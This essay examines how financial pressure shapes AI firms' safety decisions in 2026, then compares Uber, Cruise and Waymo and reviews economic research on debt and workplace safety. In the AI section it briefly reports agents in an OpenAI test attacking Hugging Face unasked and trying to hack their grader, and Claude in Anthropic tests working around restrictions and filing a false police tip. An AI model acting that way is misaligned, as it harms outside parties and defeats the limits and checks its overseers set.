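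Anthropic was well placed to bear the cost of restricting Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, although its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. Anthropic's revenue still more than doubled in the second quarter, though it might have grown even faster without the restriction. The company also raised $65 billion in May without having to lift the restriction.

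A shortage of compute may have made the decision easier. Anthropic was renting expensive short-term capacity a few months later, and chips that served Mythos could not serve customers of its other models. This inference about costs is not evidence of motive. Anthropic's stated reason was the danger of cyberattacks, and Epoch AI's findings partly support it.

On June 9, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Its safeguards sent some risky requests to a weaker model, so Anthropic could now sell to most customers while keeping some of the protection. Mowshowitz lists "data retention issues" with Fable among the reasons the company grew more slowly in the third quarter. If Anthropic was keeping customers' data to detect misuse, that safeguard may have cost it sales.

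### The call to slow down

By September 2026, employees of the leading firms were pressing their own bosses to slow down. More than 1,000 people at frontier AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to help pace the development of automated AI research, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, had just left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives".

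In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) called on companies to make their models more capable at a slower pace. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The other was that during a test at OpenAI, a large group of AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code, without being asked to. The agents also tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

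Amodei wanted firms to take enough time to make each model safe, but did not propose that they stop training. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if firms used it well. He also thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour.

His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier firm gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the same continuing access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
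- Firms in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise prevent it.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to taking only the first step, the use of evaluators, without its rivals. Evaluators cost little and slow a firm down only if they find a problem it chooses to fix. Slowing development would be more expensive, and Anthropic made that step depend on its rivals. Amodei presented this as an advantage because a coordinated slowdown would give firms time for safety work without losing their commercial position.

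Musk replied that "Dario is right" but apparently made no commitment for xAI. Altman also agreed and promised outside oversight similar to Anthropic's. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Altman told employees OpenAI was considering slowing down too.

In the week before the essay, OpenAI postponed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards. Gibson links the delay to a critical cybersecurity threshold. If OpenAI expected Astra to reach the "Critical" level, its own framework required the safeguards, so the delay may have only fulfilled an existing obligation. Customers were using Astra by late October, so the delay was also short. OpenAI was still raising money at the time, but the recent attack on Hugging Face gave it a strong reason to avoid another incident.

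In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions. Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also doubts that evaluators would stay independent. If Anthropic's backers paid them about what its own staff earn, they would depend on the firm they were checking. If they earned far less, many would eventually apply for jobs there. Banks also have supervisors in their offices, but only because governments require it.

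The leader gains from freezing everyone's position, as Karpf suggests. But a general slowdown would also have reduced the growth Anthropic needed to pay for its compute and kept OpenAI from falling further behind. The proposal is about equally consistent with self-interest and sincere concern.

On October 9 Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction. In July one model had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The suspension cost Anthropic little revenue because it affected tests, not customers, but tests without the internet may miss problems that appear only on real websites. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to prevent another embarrassment,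 since it was less than three weeks from publishing its prospectus. But the incidents alone would have justified the suspension, and nothing public connects it to the listing.

### From the essay to the prospectus and back

Amodei wrote in his essay that AI self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". Anthropic published its prospectus six weeks later, on October 26. Mowshowitz reads it as making self-improvement the core of the business plan. He also concludes that Anthropic would accept evaluators even if other firms did not, but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

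The essay promised nothing beyond what is in the prospectus, so the two documents are consistent on commitments. But Amodei described a threat to the world that called for a slower pace, while the prospectus presents much of the same threat as a risk to the company's operations. Nolan reports that, according to the prospectus, misaligned models could undermine Anthropic's own safety research, and its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline".

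The documents differ partly because they serve different purposes. A company that sells shares can face lawsuits if it hides a commercial risk, so its lawyers have good reason to stress what would happen if rivals got ahead. Gibson notes that Amodei wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Even so, an investor who relied on the prospectus would not have expected Anthropic to slow down alone.

On November 30, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had put off its next model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, until at least January (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). CEO Dario Amodei said he could extend the six-week delay if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model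 to address security*, 2026).

*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones. If a firm finished a better model every ten weeks, this wait would leave its researchers working with the previous one a fifth of the time.

More than 100 employees were also moving to safety work (Constantin, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026). They are only about 2 percent of a workforce of more than 5,000, but they are a large addition to the safety staff if Olson was roughly right that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 170 safety staff between them.

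Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial". If Anthropic's revenue would otherwise have kept rising by $5.4 billion a quarter, and all of that growth depended on new models, releasing them six weeks late for a year would cost about $10 billion. That is less than 5 percent of the $220 billion or more in cash that Anthropic had after its November listing. The true cost is probably lower, because existing models can also win new customers and the chips reserved for training can do other work during the delay.

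Anthropic's shares rose on news of the pause, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One rise cannot show that shareholders value caution, since they may have liked the prospect of rules for rivals or lower spending on training, and other news may have moved the price. But the rise is hard to reconcile with the fear that public shareholders would punish any delay. A delay that let a rival take Anthropic's customers would test investors' tolerance much more severely.

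Critics of the industry thought the delay was too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes Amodei's new proposals, including laws to limit the pace of development, but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. When Amodei (2026) announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

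### Why firms paid for caution

Firms may give up time or revenue for safety when they are ahead of competitors, when the loss is small, or when the danger threatens their own business. The table applies each of these explanations to the five cases in which a firm accepted such a loss.

| Decision in 2026 | Was the firm clearly ahead? | Was the expected cost small? | Did the danger threaten the firm itself? |
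|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | No | No | Not mainly |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | Yes, in hacking ability | Unclear | Yes |
| OpenAI delays Astra | No | Probably | Yes |
| Anthropic suspends internet access in tests | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic delays its next training run | No | Affordable | Partly |

Being ahead of competitors explains the fewest cases. It fits Mythos and Anthropic's 2022 decision to hold back its first Claude model, which came out after ChatGPT. But OpenAI delayed Astra while trying to catch up with Anthropic, and Anthropic delayed its training run after OpenAI had regained ground. A lead seems to make caution easier, but it doesn't seem to be necessary.

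The idea that firms choose safety when it costs them little fits better, but it is a weak explanation because nobody knows in advance what a delay will cost. Holding back Claude in 2022 may have seemed likely to cost Anthropic little, yet it gave OpenAI the chance to build a much larger consumer business. The Pentagon dispute is the clearest exception to the low-cost explanation, since Anthropic knew it was risking far more than one contract.

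Concern about harm to the firm itself could explain most of the cases, particularly those involving cyberattacks. Investigators can often trace an attack to a model, and the victims may be the firm's customers or a government that can punish it. However, this motive is mostly inferred. The firms cited danger to the public as their reason, and a decision that serves both the public and the firm does not show which mattered more.

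Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances. The record supports this more qualified view. Amodei also says that caution can benefit the company commercially. When new employees say they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in it. A firm that recruits good researchers this way recovers part of the practice's cost.

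The public record probably makes firms look more careful than they are. They announce their delays, but outsiders learn of shortened tests only if someone talks to a reporter. Nobody knows how often a firm considered waiting and decided against it.

No public record shows investors demanding either speed or caution in any of these cases. OpenAI raised a large round just before it shortened its tests, and Anthropic did the same just before it decided to drop its pledge, but Anthropic also raised a great deal while it was withholding Mythos. Money from investors willing to wait for profits was available in all three cases, so it cannot explain why the firms were careful in only one.

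## Self-driving cars: three ways of funding a dangerous technology

Developers of self-driving cars also lost money for years in the hope of being first, and their mistakes could kill people. Uber, a loss-making ride-hailing company, funded its self-driving unit with investors' money. General Motors (GM) supported Cruise with profits from making cars, and Google's parent, Alphabet, supported Waymo with profits from its search engine.

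Travis Kalanick, Uber's founder and then its chief executive, expected a winner-take-all market. He said in 2016 that if a rival built a cheaper or better self-driving service first, "then Uber is no longer a thing", according to Business Insider's *Travis Kalanick on Uber's bet on self-driving cars*.

### Uber

Uber spent $230 million on self-driving research in 2016, $384 million in 2017 and $457 million in 2018, according to the company's prospectus (Carrier Management, 2019). These figures include smaller projects such as a flying car. Employees who spoke to Business Insider in 2018 put the unit's budget higher, at $600 million to $1 billion a year.

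Even with the money, Uber clearly lagged behind Waymo. In 2017 Waymo's test cars averaged almost 5,600 miles between human interventions, while in March 2018 Uber's were still missing a target of 13 miles, according to Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash*. The true gap may have been smaller, because companies tested on different roads and counted interventions differently.

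Dara Khosrowshahi, who replaced Kalanick in 2017, considered closing the unit. Its managers planned to win him over with a demonstration ride around April 2018, and Uber hoped to start a self-driving service in Arizona by that December. In November 2017 the product team asked for no more than one "bad experience" per ride in a public demonstration planned for the end of 2018. Two days later, engineers announced that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency. They said this was for safety, because the immature software often detected obstacles that weren't there and sudden braking could startle other drivers. Some employees told Business Insider that managers also wanted a smoother ride for Khosrowshahi.

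Uber had also just cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one. Previously, one operator had watched the road while the other recorded the software's mistakes. Now one person did both. Morris (2018) reports in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* that some employees objected on safety grounds. Uber later told federal investigators that a new tablet had made recording easier and that using one operator per car let it run more test cars.

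On the night of March 18, 2018, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and with each switch it discarded the record of her earlier movements. As a result, it did not predict that she would cross the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

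The software then delayed braking for one second, as Uber's engineers had designed it to do in case of a false alarm. By that time a collision was unavoidable, and the engineers had not programmed the car to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. Uber had also switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, because the two companies' radar systems could interfere with each other. Simulations by Volvo suggested that its system might have prevented the collision or made it less severe.

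The operator was the only remaining safeguard, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as a contributing factor. The unit had more than 1,000 employees but no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. Managers could check on operators through cameras in the cars but rarely did, even though they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in the previous year. Days before the crash, a manager warned of routine accidents and a weak safety culture (Corbett, 2018, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*).

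Uber could easily have afforded a second operator in each test car. It employed 254 operators in Tempe. If each cost $60,000 a year, hiring a partner for every one of them would have cost about $15 million, or 3 percent of the unit's research spending in 2018. Pairing the existing operators instead would have cut test miles by about half when Uber was trying to catch up.

After the crash Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. It resumed with two operators in each car, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles an hour. Engineers changed the frequency of Uber's radar so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

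Investors kept funding the unit after the death. In 2019 Toyota, its supplier Denso and a SoftBank fund invested $1 billion in it at a valuation of $7.25 billion, according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *Debevoise Advises Toyota as an Investor in Uber’s Advanced Technologies Group* (2020). Axios' *Uber committed to self-driving cars, despite setbacks* (2019) reports that by then Uber's prospectus predicted the company would rely on human drivers for the foreseeable future. Being first therefore no longer looked essential to Uber's survival.

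But the unit was burning about $500 million a year, and in 2020 SoftBank, the venture firm Benchmark and other investors privately urged Khosrowshahi to reconsider. That December Uber agreed to transfer the unit to Aurora, a startup (Chapman and Hull, 2020, *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora*). Uber added $400 million in cash, and it and the unit's other owners received 40 percent of Aurora, which was valued at $10 billion. The deal therefore valued the unit at about $3.6 billion, half its valuation the year before.

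### Cruise

GM bought Cruise in 2016. Two years later SoftBank's fund promised Cruise $2.25 billion, but $1.35 billion depended on its cars being ready for commercial use. GM bought out the fund in 2022 and supplied the $1.35 billion itself. Cruise had operating losses of more than $10 billion from 2016 to 2024 and revenue of less than $500 million, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. Silicon UK puts GM's own investment at $2.4 billion, but Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024) puts it at more than $10 billion, which is easier to reconcile with the losses.

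GM tolerated these losses but expected rapid growth. It had told shareholders that Cruise could have $50 billion in annual revenue by 2030. In August 2023 California allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state asked the company to halve its fleet in the city. Cruise complied but continued to expand elsewhere, including Texas and Arizona.

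On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The car's software failed to detect her underneath and treated the collision as a side impact. The car then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise employees left the dragging out of their spoken summary to federal regulators the next morning. They tried to show a video, but technical problems kept the part with the dragging from playing. Cruise gave the regulators the full video that afternoon, but left the dragging out of its written report and did not add it to a second report ten days after the crash, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

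California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the collision, and Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country. Its fines were small by comparison, totaling about $2.1 million: a $500,000 criminal fine, $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator and $112,500 to California's utilities commission. GM later expected to save more than $1 billion a year by restructuring Cruise, so the fines equaled less than one day of those savings.

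Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, found that the company had not intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). But ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving regulators a false record with intent to impede or influence their investigation. The report is also a poor guide to what GM, Cruise's owner, wanted. GM was also the law firm's client, and the report leaves out GM's internal discussions, as Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*.

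GM paid for Cruise for another year and then stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. GM (2024) cited the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market. Cruise had spent much of that year off the road, while Waymo had grown to more than 100,000 paid rides a week.

### Waymo

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009. Around 2013 it dropped a motorway driving aid that it might have sold early, after cameras showed employees dozing and putting on make-up at the wheel while testing it. Its managers concluded that people would not reliably supervise a car that mostly drove itself, though Uber relied on such supervision five years later.

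By October 2017, Waymo had driven 3.5 million test miles on public roads and was carrying selected Arizona residents, according to Waymo (2017). The total had passed 20 million by the time of its next safety report (Waymo, 2020). In October 2020, eleven years after the project began, Waymo opened a fully driverless service to the public in a Phoenix suburb.

Alphabet was Waymo's only large backer until 2020, when Waymo announced $2.25 billion of funding from a group that included outside investors. Waymo raised another $5.6 billion in 2024 and $16 billion in February 2026. Alphabet combines Waymo's results with those of other ventures, so the full amount it has lost on Waymo is not public.

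Showing that a self-driving car is safe takes a great many miles of driving. In 2018, road accidents in the United States killed 36,560 people, or about one for every 90 million miles driven. Even if Waymo's cars had been as dangerous as average human drivers, they would probably have killed nobody in their first 20 million miles. Researchers therefore compare injuries, which are much more common.

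*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, compares the company's crash rate per mile with the rate of police-recorded crashes for human-driven cars in the same cities and on similar roads. The Waymo crashes come from reports that companies must file with the federal regulator. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury-causing collisions with other vehicles at intersections, and were not significantly worse in any of the 11 types of crash studied. The company's later figures cover 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025 and show roughly 80 percent fewer injury crashes and 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries.

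The exact percentages are uncertain because people often don't report minor crashes to the police, and the researchers had to estimate how many were missing. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. Insurance data avoid the first problem. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo had two claims for bodily injury in 25.3 million miles, while human drivers would have had about 26 over the same distance.

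A fleet of self-driving cars can have a low average collision rate and still have a dangerous fault. In September 2023 Cruise published a comparison in which its cars had 65 percent fewer collisions than human ride-hailing drivers over a million miles. Days later, one of them dragged a pedestrian along a street. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses.

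### Money, position, regulators and management

| | Uber's unit | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of money | Loss-making parent | Profitable parent | Profitable parent |
| Did managers fear closure? | Yes, before the crash | No sign of it before the crash | No sign of it |
| Position in the race | Far behind | Close to the front | Usually first |
| Where it tested or operated | Arizona and elsewhere | California and elsewhere | Both states and elsewhere |
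| Outcome | Transferred to Aurora | Lost its funding | Still growing |

Uber and Waymo fit the slack hypothesis. Uber's managers took risks when they feared that their new chief executive would close the unit, while Waymo's managers had time to abandon a product and start again. But Cruise's owner, GM, was profitable and had accepted losses for seven years before the collision, and Cruise still expanded faster than it could manage safely. GM was patient about profit but wanted growth, much like the investors in the race hypothesis.

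The size of a company's lead explains the three cases about as well as investor patience does. Waymo could go slowly because it was ahead, while Uber cut its crews to catch up. But Waymo was ahead partly because Alphabet had paid for the work since 2009, so three cases are too few to separate the effect of a lead from the effect of the patience that helped create it.

Regulation does not explain why Waymo was more careful, since Waymo operated under the same light rules as Uber in Arizona and needed the same permits as Cruise in San Francisco. Regulation mattered more after something had gone wrong. Regulators in San Francisco quickly stopped Uber's tests after its cars ran red lights in December 2016, but Arizona let Uber continue until eight days after Herzberg's death. The NTSB criticised Arizona for having no process to review the safety of tests before they began.

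A regulator's power to withdraw a permit can also tempt a firm to hide what happened in a crash. Cruise had far more to lose from a suspension than from a fine, so it had a strong incentive to make the collision look less serious. Permit withdrawal works best when regulators can get evidence without relying on the firm's account.

Management most directly explains the failures at Uber. After the crash, the unit restored the second operator and the emergency braking under the same leader and parent company, and it spent more that year than in 2017. It therefore had the money and knowledge to take these precautions earlier. But its managers had set their priorities partly out of fear that the unit would be closed, so the parent company's impatience probably contributed.

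Chance also played a large part in these outcomes. A more attentive operator might have saved Herzberg and left Uber's weaknesses hidden, and Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian only because another driver had thrown her into its path. Uber and Cruise also drew attention because of their accidents. Argo AI, a rival backed by Ford and Volkswagen, closed in 2022 without a comparable scandal after its owners stopped funding it, so a firm could lose its investors' support even if its cars drove safely.

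### Harm that is harder to trace

A car crash leaves a victim at a known place, a vehicle with a known owner and, in these cases, a recording. The NTSB could establish what Uber's software had done to within a tenth of a second. If criminals use an AI model to prepare a cyberattack, the victims may never learn which model it was, or that the attackers used one at all. The AI firm may hold the only records of the conversation, and if the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer will have none.

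Several firms' models may also contribute to the same attack. Criminals could find a flaw with one model and write the program that exploits it with another, and each developer could say that its model did little harm. A self-driving company can expect to lose its permit after one well-documented injury, but an AI firm that expects nobody to trace the harm to it has a weaker financial reason to prevent that harm, even if its investors would pay for the precautions.

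## What happens to safety when money runs short

Uber's managers took risks with their test cars because they feared closure, although their unit still had plenty of money. An AI firm that was running out of cash might take greater risks. Economists have several explanations for why financial strain could make a firm less careful, and they have looked for the effect in airlines, factories, supermarkets and mines.

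### Why a firm under strain may neglect safety

A firm close to bankruptcy may gamble, because its owners keep the gain if the gamble works while lenders and the public bear most of the loss if it fails. Suppose a firm must repay $100 million next year. If it tests its new model thoroughly, the firm will certainly be worth $90 million. If it releases the model at once, the firm has a 30 percent chance of being worth $160 million and a 70 percent chance of an accident that leaves it worth $20 million and costs the public $50 million. The table gives the average outcome in millions of dollars.

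| | Test thoroughly | Release at once |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | 0 | 18 |
| Lenders | 90 | 44 |
| Public | 0 | −35 |
| Total | 90 | 27 |

The early release destroys $63 million of value, but the owners prefer it because testing leaves them with nothing. If the firm owed only $10 million, they would expect $80 million from testing and $52 million from an early release, so they would test.

Managers may be more cautious than owners because they could lose their jobs. Gormley and Matsa found in *Playing it Safe?* (2016) that unmonitored managers often sacrifice some of the firm's value to make financial distress less likely. We should therefore expect managers to gamble mainly when failure is so close that caution would no longer save their jobs.

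Heavy debts can also lead a firm to turn down a safety measure that would more than pay for itself, a problem economists call debt overhang. Suppose a firm owes $100 million and is equally likely to be worth $120 million or $60 million next year. Its owners could spend $8 million to prevent an accident that would otherwise happen in the bad case, raising the firm's value in that case to $80 million. The measure is worth $10 million on average, more than it costs. But in the bad case the lenders take everything, so they would get the extra $20 million and the owners would get nothing for their $8 million. If the firm owed only $50 million, the owners would receive the whole benefit and would pay for the measure.

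The lenders in this example could gain by paying for the measure themselves or by forgiving some of the debt. In practice, a firm may have many lenders, who would have to agree on how to share the cost. They would also find it hard to check how much safer the measure made the firm.

Even a company with little debt may cut safety spending to meet a quarterly profit forecast. When eBay missed analysts' forecast by one cent a share in late 2004, its share price fell 22 percent. Suppose a company worth $10 billion is about to miss its forecast, which would lower its share price by 5 percent. A manager who owns $20 million of its shares would lose $1 million. Cancelling $5 million of safety training would let the company meet the forecast but cost it $12 million two years later, and the manager's share of that cost would be only $24,000.

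### Debt, profit and accidents

Airlines are a good place to study how finances affect safety because their accidents are hard to hide. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared accidents at 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their profits in the previous year. When an airline's operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate was about 7.4 percent lower, or 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42. The relationship was stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, so it cannot be explained entirely by well-managed airlines being both safer and more profitable.

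Earlier studies had found little connection between airlines' finances and accidents. Rose points out that they covered few airlines over short periods, and accidents are so rare that a small sample can easily miss a real effect. But Rose's own estimates of the effect at the smallest airlines, though two to three times the average, are imprecise, and Rose found no clear effect at the largest. Large airlines may find it easier to borrow, or federal inspectors may watch them more closely. Frontier AI firms are also large, but no inspector has comparable power over them.

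The most detailed evidence comes from workplace injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from 25,380 American workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 firms that owned them, for 2002 to 2009. When a firm's debt rose by 22 percent of its assets, injuries the next year were 5.6 percent higher. That is almost one more injury at the average workplace in the sample, which had 353 employees and about 15 injuries a year. Injuries rose after debt did, not before, which makes it less likely that the cost of injuries caused the borrowing.

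Cash was less consistently linked to injuries. The slack hypothesis predicts that a workplace will become safer when its owner has more cash. Firms that held more cash did have fewer injuries, but the difference disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw followed the same workplaces over time. Cash-rich firms may therefore be safer for some other reason, such as better management.

To separate the effect of money from that of management, Cohn and Wardlaw used three events that changed some firms' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety. For each event, they compared workplaces owned by affected firms with similar workplaces owned by unaffected firms. The percentages below are calculated from their estimates and the average injury rate.

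| Event | Firms affected | Change in injury rate | Implied change for a large shift in cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday on foreign profits, 2004 | Firms with profits abroad | About −2% | −8.7% |
| Credit crisis, 2007–08 | Firms with much debt falling due | About +3% | +11.9% |
| Doubling of the oil price, 2002–09 | Oil producers' other businesses | About −2% | −8.4% |

The last column scales the estimates up to a change in annual cash flow equal to 14.6 percent of the firm's assets, at least three times the change the events probably caused. Each test also has weaknesses. Injury trends at the two groups of workplaces had already diverged before the credit crisis, and the sample included only 19 oil producers. Still, the three events affected largely different firms, so errors could explain all three results only if they happened to push them in the same direction.

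In an earlier study, Filer and Golbe found that firms with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the study's sample was small and that a firm can cut training or supervision without breaking a rule that inspectors check. An AI firm could likewise keep every promise in its published safety policy while giving its testers less time.

Firms also let their products get worse when they are heavily in debt. The US government sends people into shops to record prices for its inflation index, and their records show when an item was missing. In *Running on Empty?*, Matsa (2011) used these records to measure how often supermarkets ran out of goods. Chains that had borrowed heavily ran out 8 to 9 percent more often, according to Kellogg Insight's *Missing in Aisle 5* (2011). After Safeway took on large debts in 1986, it cut its inventory by $75 million. Matsa estimates that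 this saved $19 million a year but reduced long-run profits by about $68 million, because some customers went elsewhere.

Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017) found a similar pattern in product recalls in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*. Recalls are closer to AI safety because a defective product can injure its users. Firms with more debt or a higher risk of financial distress had more frequent and more severe recalls. To test whether a lack of money was the cause, they used two events that reduced cash flow across whole industries. They also found more recalls at firms that had more debt due when the financial crisis began.

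### Distress, bankruptcy and targets

If debt overhang explains these results, quality should recover once a firm no longer has to pay its old debts. American bankruptcy law lets a company suspend most of those payments while it reorganises. *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* (Phillips and Sertsios, 2013) examines lost baggage and late flights at American airlines. Service got worse when airlines were in financial distress, but it was better in bankruptcy than in distress. This fits the overhang explanation, although an airline in bankruptcy may also work harder to reassure passengers who are afraid to book.

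Lenders can make safety worse if they gain influence over a firm that is still trying to repay them. A loan contract usually sets conditions, such as a limit on total debt, and a firm that breaks one may have to accept its lenders' demands. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that more employees are hurt after firms break these conditions, and attributes the increase to lenders' pressure to cut costs.

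Pressure to meet profit forecasts can make workplaces less safe even at firms in no danger of bankruptcy. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared firms that met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts with firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. The sample covered 868 firms from 2002 to 2011, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017). Firms that met or just beat forecasts had about 12 percent more injuries, as Caskey and Ozel report in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). Their employees had heavier workloads, and the firms had made unusual cuts to discretionary spending, such as training.

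The link between forecasts and injuries was weaker in industries with strong unions, in states where injuries cost employers more, and at firms with many government contracts, which they could lose over a poor safety record. Forecasts therefore seem to do the most harm where firms face the fewest consequences for injuries.

Peter Madsen, a management researcher at Brigham Young University, found a similar pattern among 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. They were safest when their profits were far above or far below their recent level, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. For every 10 percent that an airline's results differed from its target, an accident was 7 percent less likely. An airline far short of its target has little reason to skimp on maintenance this quarter, but one that is slightly short might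 reach the target by doing so. If this also holds for AI firms, a firm about to meet its revenue forecast may be more careless than one that has clearly missed it.

Analyst scrutiny does not seem to be the problem in itself. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds fewer injuries at firms with more analysts following them, especially where the firm's own controls are weak. Managers of firms with more analyst coverage also talk more about safety on investor calls.

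### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic now has to satisfy public shareholders, and economists disagree about whether such shareholders discourage long-term investment. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compared listed American firms with private ones of similar size in the same industries. It found that the listed firms invested less and responded less to new opportunities, particularly in industries where share prices react strongly to profit news. But *Investment Differences Between Public and Private Firms* (Feldman et al., 2021), which used American tax returns, found that listed firms invested more, and that firms devoted a larger share of their investment to research after going public.

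Viral Acharya and Zhaoxia Xu found in *Financial Dependence and Innovation* (2017) that listed firms did more and better research than private ones in industries that need a lot of outside money, but not in industries that can pay for research from their own sales. Frontier AI needs outside money, so on this evidence a listing should help its research, though it doesn't follow that the money would go to safety research.

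Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) compares American firms that completed an IPO with firms that planned one but withdrew, often because the stock market had fallen. The patents of firms that went public became about 40 percent less influential, measured by citations from later patents. Some of the best inventors left and those who stayed became less productive, though the firms also hired new people and bought inventions from others. An AI firm that goes public could lose experienced safety researchers in the same way, especially if the IPO makes them rich.

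Being publicly listed may make a company's workplaces less safe. In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (2021), Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw found that injury rates fell after private equity funds bought listed companies. These funds usually load the companies they buy with debt, which should have made injuries more common. Relief from quarterly targets may have mattered more than the extra debt.

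Anthropic has some protection from pressure to meet quarterly targets because its founders hold so many votes. Its shares rose when it announced a six-week training delay, but investors did not yet have a quarterly forecast to compare with its results as a listed company. The pressure will be greatest when a short delay would push a model's first sales into the next quarter.

### What an AI firm could cut first

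A firm short of cash will be most tempted by the safety cuts that raise the most money and attract the least attention. OpenAI's finances give a rough idea of the amounts. Avoiding a 90-day delay would be worth about $3 billion to it in the first quarter. If OpenAI divided its compute as Gan assumes, with 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers, moving the safety share to customers would let it serve 11 percent more of them. That would be worth about $1.1 billion on revenue of $10 billion a quarter, provided enough customers are waiting. Even if safety research had only 1 or 2 percent of the compute, the firm would gain $220 million to $440 million.

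If each of the roughly 200 safety staff that Olson counted at OpenAI costs the company $1 million a year, dismissing them all would save only $50 million a quarter, and it would attract press coverage. A firm that needed cash would therefore gain far more by shortening its tests or taking chips from its safety researchers, and it could do both without dismissing anyone.

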